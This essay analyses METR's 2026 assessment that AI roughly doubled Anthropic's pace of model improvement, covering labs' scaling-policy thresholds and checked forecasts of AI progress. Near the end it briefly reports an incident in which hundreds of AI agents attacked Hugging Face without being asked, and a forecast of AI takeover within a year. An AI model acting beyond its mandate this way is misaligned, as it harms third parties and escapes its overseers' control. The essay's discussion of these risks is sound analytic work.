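The pace at which a company's models improve is a better measure of research automation, because useless code doesn't count towards it. Until recently, outsiders had little evidence about this pace. In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, relying partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not the argument, objecting that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

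METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A company that watches only for a model able to replace its researchers could miss a long period in which AI makes those researchers much faster.

METR then worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a small team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try those models itself.

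The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same combined score on which Claude Mythos Preview had gained 16 points. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the estimate is less certain than it looks. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed. Other choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

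Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case 1.9 could still be the better guide to its real progress. The baseline is also a concern because Anthropic progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, so almost any later pace looks fast by comparison.

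After weighing all the evidence it saw, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up factor near 1.3 or 3, and it is unsure how far the gains extend to messier work.

### A lasting change of pace

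METR included unreleased models, dating each from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, which helped it distinguish a lasting change of pace from a single jump. Mowshowitz thinks these extra data points rule out a single jump at Mythos Preview with progress otherwise continuing at its old rate, though he concedes that one could argue for this from the public models alone. The extra points also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

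This is fairly good evidence that the trend bent, but it doesn't rule out a small step at Mythos followed by faster growth, as in the fit described earlier.

Since 1.9 is an average over about a year, the pace at the end of that year could be quite different. If progress had sped up steadily from the old rate to three times that rate, a straight line through the year's scores would show only twice the old rate and so understate the final pace. If a large one-off gain came early in the year, the line would overstate the final pace.

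METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It calls that guess substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that some experiments had not seemed worth a day or two of coding, and that AI now lets researchers test many more ideas.

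The staff's estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as fast came from informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, in which people voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence, which seems right given the results of the developer trial. The estimate also concerns people's own work rather than the company's overall pace, and Cotra's calculation shows why even a tenfold labour uplift might only double that pace.

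METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right about both the pace of progress and its cause, that pace roughly doubled while people were still doing or directing the most important work. This would favour the gradual view of research automation, because AI would have greatly sped up research before it could do all of it.

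### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information before publication, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to protect information that could help other developers go faster. The material METR saw but could not describe included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

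METR could still publish its main conclusions, but it acknowledges that without the redacted evidence the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. Readers unwilling to do that have mainly the index, which is compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. Publishing the redacted evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

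METR is funded by donations and accepts no fees for its evaluations, as the Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But it needs the companies' permission to see anything, and it admits that it could lose access if it criticises redactions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

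Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. His agreement carries some weight because he presumably knows what the redacted evidence shows. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a claim that its progress had doubled may appeal to investors.

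### A line at twice the old pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, sets a threshold on this smoothly varying quantity. The current version took effect on 8 July 2026. According to Cotra's summary, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to research, provided that AI's automation of research is a plausible cause.

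Anthropic had earlier described its overall gain as "well short of" a doubling, in a system card for one of its Mythos models. In the public version of its August risk report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in the private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

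METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that calling this roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

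In early November, Anthropic wrote in an amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compared METR's assessment with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it filed a second amendment saying it had determined that the threshold was met. Zinner points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that both statements can be true, because the system card covers one model, while the filing is based on expected future models and the company's overall rate of progress.

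### Whether anything changed at the line

No known change in the models or the research coincided with the crossing. If the baseline trend was about 16 index points a year, a speed-up of 1.97 means about 31.5 points a year and a speed-up of 2 means 32. METR's 95% interval runs from 24 to 45. In the simplest form of Amdahl's law, where AI does its share of the work instantly, that share rises from 49.2% to 50% when the speed-up goes from 1.97 to 2.

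The date of the crossing also depends on how one reads the policy. Anthropic has to compare its progress with the fastest pace it sustained before AI helped much, whereas METR used the trend from March 2024 to October 2025. If the fastest earlier pace was a fifth higher than METR's baseline, METR's figure of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. But AI was already helping somewhat during 2025, so METR's baseline may be slightly too fast.

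Since an expected doubling is enough, the result also depends on how far ahead the company looks. Suppose the speed-up is 1.5 today and grows by 0.1 a month. A company that counts only the speed-up it has observed would reach the threshold of 2 in five months, but it would meet the threshold today if it counted the speed-up it expects five months from now.

Other companies have drawn the line elsewhere:

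| Company | What it compares | Where the line is | Would a speed-up of 1.9 cross it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Overall progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI helped much | Twice as fast, observed or expected | Very nearly |
| OpenAI | Time to produce a new generation of model with the time equivalent progress took in 2024 | A fifth of the time, for several months | No |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress with historical rates | Substantially faster, with no number | Arguably |

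If a company's speed-up doubled every year, starting from 1x (no speed-up), it would meet Anthropic's threshold after one year and OpenAI's after about two years and four months. The company could therefore have met one threshold while still being more than a year short of the other. Google DeepMind's wording avoids false precision, but honest people could disagree for months about whether the company had met its threshold.

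OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have thresholds that depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets a lower threshold at a model that helps each researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework includes a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Full automation is closer to the decisive ability in the threshold view. But a company relying on this threshold alone would have the problem METR found in Anthropic's February report, because AI research could accelerate a great deal before a model reached it.

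An arbitrary line can still be useful if it commits a company to act and someone measures the speed-up early enough. Here the measurement was slow, and METR's view that the models of 15 July might already have crossed the line did not become public until 5 November, 113 days later. At twice its old pace, Anthropic would have done in that time what used to take it more than seven months. Brinsa argues that as models help build their successors, whether oversight happens is decided during such delays.

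The point at which automated research could keep accelerating without more computing power would be a different kind of threshold, because reaching it would affect what happens next. Research at twice the old pace may still be far from that point. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then speed up until it produced superintelligence.

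Davidson breaks the feedback loop into three links. Better models supply more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces better models. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate gain on the index brought a large increase in labour.

He changed his mind less about the second. He thinks a doubling of pace from extra labour rules out the strictest bottlenecks in computing power, but not ones that appear later. Some improvements may also emerge only in larger training runs, which extra researchers can't replace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no clear bottleneck in the next year, which counts somewhat against both worries.

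Tadepalli suspects that Anthropic's computing power for experiments grew faster than before. If so, labour may not have doubled the pace by itself, and even Davidson's case against the strictest bottlenecks fails.

The third link may be stronger than Davidson had thought, because some of the recent speed-up came from progress getting easier, for instance through reinforcement learning. He argues that the less of the speed-up someone attributes to AI labour, the more they should raise their estimate of this link's strength. The argument fails if Anthropic simply added more people and machines, and one of its own researchers said hiring was probably the main cause.

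## Forecasts that can be checked

If AI abilities grow smoothly and people can measure them, someone who follows the trends should rarely be badly surprised. Several people wrote down numbers and dates in advance, so this can be checked. A forecast can turn out too low because the trend sped up, because models already had the ability but nobody had measured it, or because the ability jumped, and only the last is direct evidence of a threshold in skill.

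### A survey about 2025

The largest set of forecasts comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. It drew 421 people, mostly through X and the site's newsletter. Epoch AI compared their median answers with what had happened by the end of 2025:

| Question | Starting point | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (a score of 1 matches the human reference) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
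| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 25% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

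The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, though some were too high and others too low. The best score on FrontierMath jumped from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3, but the median forecast for the end of the year was within a percentage point of the result. Some people may have answered after the announcement, but a jump in one score doesn't necessarily make a year-end forecast inaccurate.

The forecasters underestimated AI revenue more than any other measure. The survey's starting figure was out of date, and Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. If revenue grew steadily from there, it passed $16 billion around the start of August 2025, five months earlier than the median forecast. Yet half of the forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every job better and more cheaply than people.

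### The mathematics bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest of six problems for school students. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, gave an 8% chance that AI would win a gold medal at one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google each solved five of the six International Math Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI said its model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, in an announcement that Willison quotes in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. A commenter on Christiano's post reports that he confirmed the result.

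Yudkowsky won, although neither man had thought a gold medal likely. He had given it twice the probability that Christiano had, so an observer who had trusted the two equally could now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. Without a gold medal, the same observer could have trusted Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky. Christiano came to think this rule for updating trust was too strong for a question to which each of them had given a few hours' thought.

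He had also written that a gold medal would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff" from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that progress depends more on where people put their effort than on steady growth in model size. But he didn't think it would reveal much about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, since few people had worked on automated theorem proving. He saw almost no trend to extrapolate, so the bet is a poor test of extrapolation.

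The medal was probably not a jump in skill. Google's AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems in 2024, as Epoch AI noted shortly before the 2025 contest. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five problems solved in 2025 were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything any system had solved. Christiano had put the chance of AI solving the hardest problem at 4%. But the method changed a great deal, from a specialised system that wrote formal proofs to language models that wrote proofs in ordinary language.

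### Time horizons in 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The leading model then had a horizon of about five hours. Extending the long-run trend to the end of the year gave slightly under 20 hours, and she added a few hours in case the recent, faster pace continued.

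Less than two months later, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra raised her guess to more than 100 hours. METR's set had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once.

Results on METR's newer tasks suggest that the answer will fall between Cotra's two guesses. GPT-6 Astra, which was available by September, could do work that takes a person about 40 hours. If that length doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach roughly 80 hours by the end of December. On the same assumption, models passed 24 hours around midsummer, so Cotra's first forecast was about six months too slow.

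Steady doubling can explain this without a jump. Five hours in late November 2025 grows to about 20 hours at the end of 2026 if it doubles every six and a half months, and to about 40 if it doubles every 4.3 months, METR's figure for models since 2023. Cotra had noticed that the trend might have become steeper but allowed too little for it.

A larger group of forecasters did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Respondents forecast the longest 80% time horizon that would be reached by the end of the year. The longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

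Much of this miss came from late measurement. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in early April, so the panel was predicting a level that an existing model had almost reached. But the panel also expected progress to slow sharply. The median expert gave even odds that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, which implies that a single doubling after 2026 would take more than two years. At the recent pace, models would get from Mythos's level to eight hours in about six months. The experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown rather than extrapolate the trend.

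Greenblatt made the forecasting error that looks most like a missed threshold. He had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised this estimate to about 20 times and thought more than 100 times was plausible. He put the 50% horizon on such tasks at between a month and several years.

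Greenblatt's explanation is that an agent can write its own tests and keep working until the program passes them, so a bad decision rarely makes the whole task fail. Under the recovery formula from earlier, an agent that repairs 75% of its mistakes has a horizon four times as long as one that repairs none, and an agent that repairs 95% has a horizon 20 times as long, so a forecaster could easily misjudge the effect of recovery. He also argues that once agents recover well enough, each doubling is easier than the last, and that progress on these jobs has already reached that stage.

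If he is right, this is an abrupt gain in one kind of work. The evidence is thin because it is largely demonstrations and his own trials. He also thought the horizon at 90% reliability was far shorter. When he gave agents a difficult AI research problem instead, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. Poor ideas and poor choices about which to pursue were mostly what held them back. Even so, he almost doubled his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to a little under 30%.

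### The speed of research

Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues attribute a factor of 1.7 to AI. That best estimate is above Greenblatt's range, but he could still turn out to be right. METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of 1.3, and if AI caused 80% of that gain, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.24, which is within his range.

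Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised, including METR's own team. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5. Outside forecasters were partly learning what people inside the company already knew.

The AI Futures Project has the longest record of forecasts about automated research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year when they published it, though their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that the quantities they could measure had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

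Their dates then moved earlier. One milestone is the "automated coder", an AI system that a company would rather keep than all of its human programmers. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August the team's dates had moved only slightly earlier. At that point Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. Roughly, a company with only such AI researchers would do better than one with the best human researchers and no AI. In November, after METR's assessment, every member of the team thought this milestone would probably arrive in 2027.

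By their calculation, AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario, even though the measurements they had graded were behind it. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had already named the likely weakness, which was that they could extrapolate time horizons but didn't know which one would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. This supports the threshold view's claim that people can follow a smooth trend and still not know when its consequences will arrive. However, 2027 is a new forecast that can't be checked yet, and the team's methods give median dates from February 2027 to mid-2028.

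In the pilot study mentioned at the start, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would triple its pace for two years before 2029. The specialists' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The study measured progress in "effective compute", meaning how much more computing power the older methods would have needed to match the newer model.

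METR also asked how test results would change these answers. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the specialists' was almost unchanged at 20.5%. Success on RE-Bench's day-long problems made little difference to either group, because many already expected it. The two groups still disagreed about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the specialists' median was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%.

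Neither group is wrong yet. Doubling the pace at one company for about a year is well short of tripling it across two years. But METR found the doubling while it still doubted that AI could reliably complete research projects lasting several weeks. The study was mostly about what would happen after AI matched human researchers, and a large speed-up seems to have come before that point.

### Months early, and too low in 2026

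The forecast errors that can be measured in time are all under a year. Revenue reached the forecast level about five months early, the 50% time horizon about six, and the 80% horizon nearly eight. These errors are much smaller than one would expect if large jumps in general skill were common, which favours the gradual view. But a few months matter more than they used to, because the length of task that agents can do now doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a six-month error in timing is a threefold error in task length.

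The direction of the errors matters more for the threshold view. Some forecasts were too high. Forecasters expected higher SWE-bench scores than models achieved, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than was measured, and the eight-hour time horizon that Greenblatt had thought plausible by August 2025 did not appear. But most of the recent errors about 2026 were underestimates. Two of the biggest, on revenue and the speed of research, concerned what people accomplished with AI rather than how it scored on tests.

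Epoch AI offers a more ordinary explanation for poor forecasts of real-world effects: people had less good data to extrapolate from. This probably explains some of the error in the revenue forecasts. It is less reassuring about research, because the best data are inside the companies. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure, so more of them may surprise people because they were measured late.

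Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that security benchmarks and expert assessments had already given good reason to think leading models could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. He wrote this after the attack, so it doesn't count as a successful forecast. Here too, knowing that models had the skill was not enough to predict that hundreds of agents would use it together without being asked.

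The run of low forecasts in 2026 is weaker evidence than it looks because the forecasters are not independent. Five independent forecasters who were equally likely to guess too high or too low would all guess too low only once in 32 times. But these five rely heavily on METR's data, and Cotra works there. She also thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help when she wrote about the acceleration at Anthropic. One unexpected change of pace could have made all their forecasts too low.

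The forecasters are also a small and unusual group, mostly people who think about AI risk and publish their numbers. A forecaster who has just been badly surprised has more reason to write about it than one who was roughly right. Nearly all of these forecasts concern programming, mathematics or research. The closest to autonomous replication was a question in the survey about 2025 on whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for model autonomy from low to medium. The median answer was 65%, and OpenAI did raise it, but a company's rating is a very indirect measure of whether a program could survive on its own.

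Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual progress, has since become much more worried about the near future. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that in November Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon, thought AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. In Christiano's version of gradual progress, each doubling was always supposed to come sooner than the one before, so this change doesn't mean that he has accepted the threshold view.
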